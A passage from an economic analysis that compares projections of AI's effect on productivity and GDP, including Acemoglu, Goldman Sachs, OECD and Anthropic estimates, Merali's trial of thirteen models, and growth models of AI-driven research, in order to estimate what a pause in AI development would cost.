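| Arnon | TFP and GDP | 0.15 on average to 2035 | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | TFP | 0.25 to 0.6 | 2.5% to 6% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | Labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 | 4% to 13% |
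| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 0.68 | 6.8% |
| Hatzius and colleagues | Labour productivity | 1.5 | 15% |
| Anthropic | Labour productivity | 1.8 | 18% |

### How much work AI can do

Arnon and Acemoglu used the same ratings of the same tasks, but Arnon found twice as much exposed work. Eloundou and colleagues had sorted tasks into five groups, depending on whether AI could do none of the work, up to 50 percent, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent or all of it. For convenience, they also gave the groups evenly spaced scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu treated these scores as percentages, took 0.5 to mean that AI could do exactly half of a task, and left those tasks out. Because AI could do 50 to 90 percent of the work in these tasks, Arnon counts them at 70 percent, which raises the exposed share of the economy from 20 to 40 percent.

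Aghion and Bunel use a share of 60 percent, taken from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that jobs require rather than the tasks. Two task-based studies that Aghion and Bunel also cite found 18.5 and 19.9 percent, so their choice of study alone triples the projected gain. Models can do far more now than in 2024, and a share well above 20 percent is easy to defend today, but the 60 percent figure does not reflect that progress.

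Hatzius and colleagues made their own ratings of what work AI could do. They picked 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in O*NET, such as processing information and scheduling, and assumed that AI could do them up to difficulty 4 on a 7-point scale. Under these assumptions, AI could automate a quarter of American work.

### How much of it firms will give to AI

Acemoglu and Arnon both assume that AI will pay for itself in 23 percent of exposed tasks, a figure from a study of computer vision. Aghion and Bunel object that this assumes computing never gets cheaper. Computing costs have been falling by about 22 percent a year, and at that rate that study implies that AI would pay for itself in about 50 percent of tasks within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach 80 percent.

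Arnon also allows for the time firms take to adopt AI. Ten years after personal computers, the internet and cloud computing reached the mass market, 40 to 50 percent of workers used each of them, and Arnon expects generative AI to spread in a similar way. This is one reason less than half of the eventual gain in Arnon's projection arrives by 2035. In their OECD work on the G7, Filippucci and colleagues project gains under slow, medium and fast adoption. They expect several G7 countries to gain up to 50 percent less than the United States, because these countries have smaller finance and information technology sectors and their firms will probably adopt AI more slowly.

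AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) attributes the gap between Goldman Sachs and the OECD to a disagreement about regulation, liability and other obstacles to adoption. A simpler explanation is that the two estimates start at different times. Goldman's ten years begin only when about half of all businesses have adopted generative AI. Electric motors and personal computers took about 20 years from their invention to reach that level. AI Frontiers' chart applies Goldman's 1.5 points to the years from 2026 to 2035, which Hatzius and colleagues never did.

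### How much each task saves

Acemoglu assumed a labour saving of 27 percent. Arnon starts at about 25 percent and assumes it will rise to 40 percent over the coming decades as AI improves. The 25 percent is a rough average of seven studies, not all of which measured costs. One measured hiring instead, and found that AI help with writing a CV made applicants 8 percent more likely to get a job.

Aghion and Bunel use 40 percent from the start. They include the Copilot trial that Acemoglu left out, and they use the 25 percent gain that an early version of the support agent study found after a few months of use.

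Hatzius and colleagues relied on five studies of firms that had adopted AI, rather than on savings per task. Across those studies, output per worker at these firms grew faster by a median of 2.6 percentage points a year. All five studies date from 2022 or earlier, so they cover older kinds of AI, and firms that adopt early may be better run anyway. Goldman's calculation also assumes that 7 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and that most of them find slightly less productive work. Without those job losses, the projected boost would fall only from 1.5 to 1.2 points a year, so most of it comes from applying the older studies to generative AI.

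### Bottlenecks

All these savings could raise output less than the formula implies if the work AI speeds up cannot replace the work it doesn't. Suppose AI makes software much cheaper but does nothing for nursing. People won't use software in place of nurses, so they will spend a growing share of their money on nursing, and average productivity growth will fall towards the rate in nursing. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

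Acemoglu's main calculation and Aghion and Bunel's version leave out the effect, but the omission matters little when gains are small. *Miracle or Myth* can include it because its model has many industries that buy from each other. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that, in that model, industries with little AI may hold back the total gain.

### From 0.66 percent to 15 percent

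A gain the size of Goldman's requires only a few changes to Acemoglu's inputs. Each row below keeps all the changes above it.

| Change | Gain over ten years | Extra points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| Exposed share from 20% to 40%, as in Arnon | 1.3% | 0.13 |
| Exposed share from 40% to 60%, as in Aghion and Bunel | 2.0% | 0.20 |
| Profitable share from 23% to 50%, as computing gets cheaper | 4.3% | 0.43 |
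| Labour saving from 27% to 40%, with the Copilot trial included | 6.4% | 0.64 |
| Labour's share of costs from 53.5% to 57% | 6.8% | 0.68 |
| Output instead of TFP, with extra investment | 12% | 1.2 |
| Profitable share from 50% to 63% | 15% | 1.5 |

The sixth row is Aghion and Bunel's result:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 percent

Their 57 percent for labour's share of costs comes from an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper. The seventh row divides by the same figure to include the extra investment. I chose the number in the last row to reach Goldman's total, though it is well within Aghion and Bunel's range of 23 to 80 percent.

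Together the changes multiply the gain by 23. Exposure and adoption each account for a factor of almost three, and the saving per task for a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of 1.75 comes from measuring output instead of TFP and has nothing to do with what AI can do. Acemoglu's own figure for output is 1.16 percent, so Goldman's 15 percent is 13 times as large when both projections measure output.

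Hatzius and colleagues also reached 15 percent, but they assumed that a smaller share of work was exposed and that gains per worker were larger. Still, the example shows how much the result can change without assuming a better model. The first change comes from reinterpreting old ratings, the savings come from tools people used in 2023 or earlier, and the larger profitable share comes from cheaper computing.

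### Anthropic's conversations

Anthropic used records of what people ask Claude to do instead of the usual ratings and experiments. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long a professional would need for the task without AI and how long the user and Claude took together. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and the typical time saving was about 80 percent. In one extreme case, Claude estimated that users had done 4.5 hours of curriculum planning in 11 minutes.

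Anthropic then matched the conversations to O*NET tasks, had Claude estimate what share of each job those tasks make up, and weighted each job by its share of American wages. It assumed no gain from tasks that rarely or never appeared in the conversations. Software developers account for 19 percent of the total gain, while construction, restaurants and shops add little.

Claude therefore supplied nearly every number that matters. Anthropic checked one of them using 1,000 software tasks with known completion times. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates (1 would mean a perfect ranking). So Claude can roughly tell long tasks from short ones, at least in programming. Anthropic did not check Claude's estimates of how long people take with AI, which are also needed to calculate the time saved.

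That half is probably too low, because Claude has no data on what users do after a conversation ends. Suppose a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude, a saving of 80 percent. If the user then spends 27 minutes checking and correcting the answer, the saving is only 50 percent. If that were typical, the 1.8 points would shrink to about 0.8. Anthropic agrees that the error runs in this direction, and points out that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings. Some of those trials used older models, but METR's first trial shows that checking can take a lot of time. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in June that it had lacked information about effects outside conversations, and it has begun to survey users.

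The sample also favours tasks that suit AI, because people choose what to bring to Claude and are more likely to bring an easy contract than an unusual one. Anthropic applies the time saving on those contracts to all similar work in the economy, and assumes that everyone will use AI for it within ten years.

The company sells Claude and gains when customers and investors expect large savings, but its researchers published corrections that cut the estimate by more than half. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, repeated the calculation in January with a million chat conversations and a million requests from business customers' software. They first multiplied each saving by the share of tasks that Claude completed successfully, again as judged by Claude. This reduced the 1.8 points to 1.2 for the chats and 1.0 for the business requests.

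Next they allowed for bottlenecks within a job. A teacher who plans lessons faster still has to teach them. If wᵢ is the share of working time that task i takes and aᵢ is how many times faster AI makes it, the speedup of the whole job is

A = (Σ wᵢ·aᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the tasks in a job. If a worker spends a tenth of the week on a task that AI makes five times faster, the job as a whole becomes 17 percent more productive with σ = 1, which the original study assumed, but only 8.7 percent more productive with σ = 0.5.

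Counting hours also gives the lower figure. The same week's work now takes 92 percent of the time, and 1 / 0.92 is 1.087. The higher figure holds only if the worker still spends a tenth of the week on the task, does five times as much of it, and the extra work is valuable. That may be true of a programmer with a long list of features to build, but it is rarely true of writing memos, since few managers want five times as many.

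With σ = 0.5, the estimate falls from 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 0.9. Including success rates as well lowers it to 0.8 for the chats and 0.6 for the business requests, which puts Anthropic's estimates inside the OECD's range. If workers could easily shift towards the tasks that AI does best (σ = 1.5), the unadjusted estimate would rise to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

The same report has a more serious problem, described in a footnote. The larger sample includes many rare tasks that the first one missed. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations, as the first study did, would give about 5 points a year. Appel and colleagues counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations, and chose that threshold because it reproduces the earlier estimate of 1.8. The January report therefore does not independently confirm the first one. The method treats a task that appears 15 times in a million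 conversations as one that AI will speed up for every worker who does it, so the result depends heavily on the threshold.

Anthropic published three scenarios in September. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that American GDP in January 2030 would be $33.56 trillion without AI. GDP would be 1.6 percent higher in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the substantial one and 32 percent higher in the extreme one. The modest scenario's gain is roughly what Arnon expects for 2035, five years later. According to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), the results depend on how capable AI becomes, how fast firms adopt it and whether it replaces workers. The gaps between the scenarios would therefore measure the value of better models only if the scenarios differed in capability alone.

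### The tests

All these projections cover a whole economy. The studies behind their inputs vary in how well they establish cause and effect, from good experiments to Claude's own guesses. None of the projections allows for catching up after a pause. They differ most on whether the gain requires better models.

Anthropic's calculation holds both the models and people's skill at using them fixed for ten years. By construction, then, none of the 1.8 points depends on newer models, and delaying those models would not reduce it. People who oppose a pause therefore can't use this figure, however large, as an estimate of what a pause would cost. If the figure is right, firms could gain 18 percent from models that a pause would leave in place.

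Users might even get more out of those models during a pause. Anthropic (2026) found in March that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded about 3 to 4 percentage points more often than newer users on similar tasks. The longer-term users may have learned from experience, or people who found Claude useful may have been more likely to keep using it.

The success rates give a rough estimate of one gain that better models could bring. If Claude never failed at the tasks people already bring to it, the gain for chats would return from 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points a year, a difference of 6 percent of GDP after ten years. Delaying that improvement by a year would cost $1.8 trillion in a $30 trillion economy. With bottlenecks, perfect reliability adds only about 0.1 points a year, and the delay would cost about $300 billion. Neither figure includes tasks that people do not yet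 bring to Claude.

The other projections do not specify the dependence share. If it is zero, the reference pause costs nothing under any of them. The table shows the one-time loss for the United States at shares of one half and one, again assuming a $30 trillion economy.

| Projection | AI it assumes | Gain after ten years | Loss if s = 0.5 | Loss if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnon | Current tools, with savings that grow | 1.5% | $225 billion | $450 billion |
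| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | Tools from existing studies | 4% to 13% | $0.6 to $2 trillion | $1.2 to $3.9 trillion |
| Aghion and Bunel | Tools from existing studies, cheaper to run | 12% | $1.8 trillion | $3.6 trillion |
| Hatzius and colleagues | Difficulty 4 out of 7 | 15% | $2.25 trillion | $4.5 trillion |

Aghion and Bunel's 12 percent gain includes the effect of extra investment. Without that effect, the gain is 6.8 percent, and the losses are about $1 trillion and $2 trillion.

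The right-hand column is hard to justify for most of these projections. Goldman's difficulty 4 includes working out the interest cost of financing a new building, which current models can do. Aghion and Bunel's gain grows because computing gets cheaper, and computing would keep getting cheaper during the reference pause. The three OECD scenarios for the G7 differ in how fast firms adopt AI. A share of zero would be too low, though, because some firms may be waiting to adopt AI until models make fewer mistakes.

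Arnon's inputs come closest to implying what share of the gain depends on better AI. If the labour saving stayed at 25 percent instead of rising to 40, the gain in 2075 would be about 2.3 percent instead of 3.7, so better AI accounts for roughly three eighths of the projected gain. Delaying that part by a year would cost about $400 billion, spread over decades. The true share could be lower, because better software and fine-tuning would also raise the saving, or higher, because better models might make AI profitable in more tasks.

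Hatzius and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the tasks AI could handle while keeping everything else the same. If it could handle difficulty 6, such as analysing the cost of medical care at every American hospital, the boost would be 2.9 points a year, up from 1.5 at difficulty 4. If it could do no more than skim a short article for its main point, the boost would be 0.3. Moving from difficulty 4 to difficulty 6 is therefore worth 14 percent of GDP after ten years, and delaying that step by a year would cost $4.2 trillion. But current models can probably already do much of the work at difficulty 6, and a pause would not delay the gains from that work. The scale stops at 7, and the bank's economists did not estimate what AI beyond difficulty 6 would be worth.

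Slower adoption reduces the projected annual growth boost more than it reduces these losses. If the gains in Goldman's projection take 20 years to arrive instead of ten, the annual boost falls by half, but the eventual gain is still about 15 percent. By the delay rule, a one-year delay therefore costs the same in either case, apart from discounting.

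## An experiment that compared thirteen models

The experiments behind these projections compared work done with AI to work done without it. In 2025 Merali, an economist at Yale, ran a trial that varied the AI model.

Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. A screening survey removed about 90 percent of applicants, and almost half of those who passed had at least five years' experience. Merali randomly assigned each participant to work without AI or with one of 13 models, ranging from Llama 2 (2023) to GPT-5 (2025).

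The experiment used nine tasks, three for each profession. In one, consultants planned a skincare brand's response to a viral complaint, and in another, data analysts judged whether a shop's new checkout page had raised sales. Tasks took 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an experienced professional in their field rated it at least 5 out of 7.

Merali had run a similar experiment in 2024 with 300 translators, who translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. They took 12.3 percent less time for every tenfold increase in the training compute of the model they used, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

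### What a year of progress saved

In the newer trial, each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 15 percent. At the 8 percent rate, a task that takes 25 minutes with one model takes 23 minutes with a model released a year later.

The 8 percent comes partly from comparing people who used AI with people who didn't. Merali's calculation included the people without AI, about a third of the data, and treated them as if they had used a model from November 2022. Suppose three groups of equal size work without AI, with a model released in November 2023, and with a model released in May 2025. Tasks take 25 minutes without AI and 22 minutes with either model. Although the newer model is no better than the older one, the line that best fits these three groups still shows a saving of 1.1 minutes a year, or more than 4 percent.

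Comparing only people who had AI avoids this problem, but the result is much less clear. Their task time fell by 6.3 percent for every tenfold increase in training compute. If compute made no difference, chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 31 percent of the time. The consultants took slightly longer with larger models, though this could also be chance. Merali registered the effect of compute in advance as the trial's main analysis, and the better-known 8 percent comes from a different analysis.

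AI helped much less with tasks that required several tools, such as making a project timeline in a spreadsheet or finding figures in long PDF reports. Access to any model raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on purely analytical tasks but by only $0.34 on tasks with tools. A year of model progress cut the time spent on analytical tasks by 10.7 percent and on tasks with tools by 4.8 percent.

That gap in yearly progress is less certain than the gap in earnings, because the yearly savings are 10.5 and 9.6 percent after adjusting for participants' backgrounds. The models could only read and write text in a chat window, so participants had to operate the tools themselves. Agents can now do much of that work.

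### Better models, similar work

The results on the quality of the work matter most for a pause. Merali also had 11 of the models do the analytical tasks alone, and graders marked their answers by the same standard. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the models' grades by 0.51 points. The best models averaged more than 6 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people without AI.

People who worked with a model averaged about 4.3, whichever model they used. They improved the answers of weak models, which scored about 3.5 alone, but their work with the strongest models was worse than what those models produced alone. The data are still consistent with a gain in people's scores of about a quarter of a point per tenfold increase in compute, half of what the models gained on their own.

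Merali suggests that people can improve a model's answer only if it is not much better than their own work, and that otherwise their changes lower its quality towards their own level. There are other possible explanations. Participants earned more per hour if they finished quickly, and those who asked for help with only part of a task may never have seen how well the model could do the whole task.

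The pattern did not hold in the 2024 trial, where translators' grades rose by 0.25 points for each tenfold increase in compute. This may be because a translation requires fewer decisions from the user than a consulting memo, which gives the user fewer chances to make the model's output worse.

If people keep rewriting what AI produces, better models mainly save them time, and a pause would lose only that saving. Firms that let AI work alone would also get the higher quality and save nearly all of the worker's time. That would make better models more valuable, but on short tasks like Merali's, firms would not have to wait for them, because the best models of 2025 already scored close to the top of the scale. A firm could gain a lot during a pause just by teaching its staff when to leave a good answer unchanged.

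The dependence share is likely to be much higher for long projects that AI does alone than for the short tasks in the trial. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* compares tests of AI working alone on tasks that take professionals between a couple of hours and several days. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that take people several days, the best models scored below 5 percent at the time. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Better software around the models may explain part of that rise, since Epoch AI thinks the first tests understated what the models could do. But much of it probably came from better models, which a pause would have delayed.

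### From 8 percent to 20 percent

Merali used the trial to project American productivity over the next decade with Acemoglu's formula. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Participants with AI earned 81.3 percent more basic pay per minute than those without it. Merali takes this as the productivity gain from current models.
2. If task time falls by 8 percent a year, tasks will take 0.92⁵, or 66 percent, of their current time after five years. Merali uses the fifth year as an average for the decade.
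3. Workers will then produce 1.813 / 0.66 = 2.75 times as much as they would without AI, a gain of 175 percent.
4. AI can affect 19.9 percent of tasks, and labour makes up 57 percent of their cost. The gain for the economy is

0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 = 0.199, or about 20 percent

The 2024 paper used the same formula but assumed that AI would make workers 61 percent more productive at these tasks, which gave 6.9 percent. Most of the difference between 6.9 and 20 percent therefore comes from assuming a larger gain per task, and that assumption has several problems.

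The 81.3 percent figure is too high because it comes from dividing the gain by earnings of $0.69 a minute, while people without AI averaged $0.98. The $0.69 is the constant in a regression that adjusts for profession and task, so it seems to describe one reference group rather than everyone who worked without AI. Dividing the unadjusted gain by $0.98 gives 50 percent.

Even 50 percent overstates how much time AI saved. People with AI took only 6 percent less time on average, or 9 percent less after adjusting for profession and task, and neither saving is clearly different from zero. The gain in average earnings per minute is larger because that average depends heavily on the people who finish fastest. If two people each take 20 minutes over a $15 task, they both earn $0.75 a minute. If AI lets one finish in 5 minutes while the other takes 35, their total time is the same, but their average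 earnings rise to $1.71 a minute.

The formula also requires a cost saving, but Merali uses an increase in output. Someone who produces 175 percent more per hour needs 64 percent less time for the same work. Acemoglu made the same mistake with the support agents, but it made little difference because their gain was only 14 percent. The table corrects these problems one after another.

| Change, keeping those above it | Projected gain |
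|---|---|
| Merali's inputs | 19.9% |
| Current productivity gain of 50% instead of 81.3% | 14.5% |
| Cost saving instead of increase in output | 6.4% |
| Average time saved (9%) instead of earnings per minute | 4.5% |

The 4.5 percent figure would rise to about 6 percent if firms did more of the work that AI makes cheaper, so that its share of their spending stayed the same. Even 4.5 percent is almost seven times Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, mainly because Acemoglu assumed AI would pay for itself in 23 percent of exposed tasks, while Merali assumes 100 percent. With Acemoglu's 23 percent, the 4.5 percent would fall to about 1 percent.

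### Can the trend continue?

Merali assumes that AI will pay for itself in every exposed task because it costs little to run. The answers for all the translators in the 2024 trial cost less than a dollar in total. For chatbots, this low cost is a good reason to reject Acemoglu's 23 percent, but it is a weaker reason for agents, which may work for hours on one task. Firms also need time to adopt a tool, even if it is free.

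Merali takes the 19.9 percent share of tasks from Acemoglu, and using Arnon's share instead would double the projected gain. Merali also keeps the share fixed for ten years, so the projection includes gains from better models doing the same tasks faster but leaves out gains from work that AI cannot do at all today.

It is also unclear whether task time can keep falling by 8 percent a year for a decade. Training compute grew about sixfold a year during the period the trial covers, and ten more years at that pace would multiply it about 70 million times. If compute grows more slowly, better methods will have to make up the difference. And as long as people still have to read the source material and check the results, task time can't keep falling by the same percentage.

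However, progress may have accelerated since the trial. One sign is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained to be a useful assistant. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But scores on capability tests have not accelerated as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

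If task time were now falling twice as fast, in line with METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, the yearly saving would be about 15 percent. The trial cannot show whether task time is falling that fast, because it included no models newer than GPT-5.

The trial's design could bias the results in either direction. It tested chatbots without tools, which probably save less time than current agents do. But the tasks took less than an hour and came with complete instructions, and AI may save a smaller share of the time on projects that last for days and involve other people.

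### More compute or better methods

AI companies can improve their models by using more training compute or finding better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines the second kind of progress as using better algorithms or data to reach the same capability with less compute. The distinction matters because some pause proposals would limit only compute.

Merali divided the yearly saving of 8.3 percent between training compute and better methods. By the trial's estimate, sixfold growth in training compute accounts for 4.8 points, and Merali attributes the other 3.5 to better methods. The paper gives the shares as 56 and 44 percent, although the point figures imply 58 and 42.

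This split is little better than a guess, because the 4.8 points come only from people who used AI, while the 8.3 percent also includes people who didn't. The effect of compute is also so uncertain that compute could account for none or all of the yearly saving.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that methods matter more. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, can see training data that the company normally keeps secret. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish warns that a regulatory threshold at that level could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*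 (2026).

Companies can also improve a model a great deal after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had similar losses but scored 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. But reinforcement learning also uses compute, so these scores do not show that better methods alone were responsible for the gains.

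Methods are hard to separate from compute in practice, because many of them help much more in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger one 4 times as efficient. Two innovations of this kind account for 91 percent of the efficiency gains in a study described in *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*. A limit on compute could therefore make future methods less useful. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that such limits are unlikely to stop advances that need little compute but could slow those that need a lot, which are often the largest advances.

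A one-year cap on training compute would still cost less than the reference pause, because companies could keep training stronger models with better methods. The cap would give up 56 percent of the year's gain by Merali's split, or less than half if Kaplan is right.

The reference pause rules out stronger models however companies make them, but research on methods continues, which would help companies catch up afterwards. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) would also restrict the build-up of unused methods to prevent companies from catching up this way after a limit on pretraining loss. That would make the slowdown more durable but also increase the economic loss.

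### The tests

Merali's trial comes closer than the earlier experiments to the comparison needed to estimate the cost of a pause, because it compared different models. Random assignment makes it good evidence of cause and effect, but the 8 percent figure combines the benefit of newer models with the benefit of having AI at all. The trial covers only nine tasks and does not measure how quickly companies would catch up after a pause. The projection for the whole economy also depends on Acemoglu's inputs.

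Unlike most projections, Merali's implies a dependence share. With current models alone, the formula gives 0.199 × 0.813 × 0.57, or 9.2 percent. The other 10.7 points of the 19.9 percent gain require better models, so s is about 0.54. By the delay rule, a one-year delay costs

0.54 × 0.199 × 1 = 0.107, or 10.7 percent of a year's GDP

In a $30 trillion economy, that is $3.2 trillion. But this figure includes the errors in the projection, and there is a simpler way to avoid most of them. People would keep today's models during a pause, so the calculation can leave out the 81.3 percent and count only the labour that newer models would save. After five years at 8 percent a year, tasks would take 34 percent less time than they do with today's models:

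0.34 × 0.199 × 0.57 = 0.039, or 3.9 percent

All of this saving requires better models, so s is 1, and a one-year delay costs about $1.2 trillion. Across the confidence interval for the 8 percent, with the other inputs held fixed, the loss ranges from about $90 billion to $1.9 trillion.

The $1.2 trillion assumes that every new model over the five years comes out a year late. If companies closed the gap steadily in the year after the pause, the loss would be about 0.9 percent of a year's GDP, or $270 billion. If companies did not catch up, a cap on training compute alone would cost about $650 billion by Merali's split. None of these estimates includes work that today's models cannot do, or the higher quality that firms could get by letting better models work alone.

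## Growth models in which AI does research

The projections discussed so far count savings on work that people already do. AI may also do research, which could matter far more because one discovery can raise output across the economy and help pay for the next. Economists have modelled economies in which AI does research, or research and nearly every other job. Growth in these models ranges from about 2.5 percent a year to more than 30 percent, and the difference comes mostly from assumptions that are very hard to check.

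### When growth speeds up

Models of research usually start with an equation for how fast technology improves:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^φ

A is the level of technology, R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and it is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

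*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that λ/φ is about 0.32 for the United States, which means research effort has to grow by about 3 percent a year to keep technology improving by 1 percent a year. The number of human researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, so growth eventually slows.

If AI can do a researcher's job, anyone who buys more computers can run more researchers. Research effort then grows with output instead of population. Suppose output is

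Y = A × K^β

where K is the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI workers. Now double the machines and the research effort. If β is 1, twice as many machines make twice as much, and the extra research eventually makes technology 25 percent better than it would otherwise have been (2^0.32 = 1.25). Output rises by a factor of 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. The economy can then afford to more than double its machines and research again, so growth speeds up.

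If β is only 0.5, the same doubling raises output by a factor of about 1.8. Each round of investment then pays for a smaller one, and growth levels off. The dividing line is

λ/φ + β > 1

With Bloom and colleagues' estimate, growth speeds up if β is above 0.68. There is good reason to expect β to be near 1, since a second copy of every factory, computer and power station should produce as much as the first. β would be lower if production also needed something nobody can make more of, such as land.

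### Growth from copying workers

Output can also grow very fast without better technology, if AI workers are cheap enough. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that enough computing to replace one worker would cost about $15,000, assuming the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. An economy that invested 20 percent of its output could then grow by more than 30 percent a year. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost rises to $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Falling chip prices make such growth easier to achieve, but the calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

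Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also get fast growth from machines that replace workers. They assume that tasks differ in how much computing they require and that machines take over harder tasks as computing improves. If machines take over about 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by roughly 2 percent a year, as it does now. In two other scenarios machines can do everything within 20 years or within five. Growth then settles at 18 percent a year:

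growth = (output per dollar of capital − discount rate − depreciation) / η

= (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18

Here η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which affects how much they save. The 18 percent growth rate follows from four assumed numbers. If a dollar of capital produced 30 cents of output a year instead of 50, growth would be 8 percent.

This result does not involve research. If machines also do research in Korinek and Suh's model, enough automation can make growth rise without limit. Growth eventually stops if the model instead includes a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals.

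*GATE* (2025) describes a more detailed model by Epoch AI. It links spending on chips and algorithms to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to output, part of which pays for more AI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and that growth above 30 percent requires AI to do 50 to 70 percent of them.

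With its default settings, GATE predicted growth of 23 percent for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call far too high to be plausible. It also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho added three obstacles to the model: investors unsure how much AI can automate, developers who capture only part of the benefit, and workers who cannot move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

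GATE leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, and including it would make the projected growth faster. But Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that the model also assumes software can perfectly replace human labour in every task, when many tasks would require robots.

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output rises at least 30 percent above its previous peak. After reviewing nine objections, they judge explosive growth about as likely as not this century if AI can do nearly all the work that people do. They warn against high confidence in either direction, and their judgement concerns an economy unlike any that exists.

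### Weak links

The main objection to these models is that slow tasks hold back the whole economy if it cannot do without them. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has made this argument in several papers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes another of his examples. An ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but the people who work at these desks are not 100 million times as productive.

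Suppose a laboratory needs 100 weeks to develop a drug, 50 for analysis and 50 for tests on patients. If AI makes the analysis instant, each drug takes 50 weeks and the laboratory can develop twice as many. A better AI for analysis would add nothing, because the analysis already takes no time.

Aghion, Jones and Jones made this argument about whole economies in 2019. In their model, tasks with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending (Baumol's cost disease), which can hold back research as well as ordinary production. Growth can still explode if AI fully automates both.

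Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share x of all costs:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − x))^(σ/(1−σ))

σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If x and σ are both one half, output only doubles. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, output rises by about 35 percent. They estimate that work people could do remotely on a computer accounts for a third of GDP. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 20 percent.

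These figures are probably too low, because the calculation assumes that people who used to do the automated tasks stay idle. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, they move to the remaining tasks, so output quadruples instead of doubling when half of the tasks become instant and σ is one half.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most growth came from automating new tasks, because slow tasks, the weak links, soon limited the gains from improving machines at tasks they already did.

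That estimate depends on ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti used to judge when machines had taken over each task, a step they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. If the true rate of automation was half the rate based on ChatGPT's answers, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

A pause would not freeze automation in this way, because firms would keep finding new tasks for existing models. Still, if Jones and Tonetti are right, most of the eventual gain from AI will come from tasks that machines cannot do yet. Many of those tasks will require better models, which is a reason to expect a high dependence share over the long run.

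### Two futures with weak links

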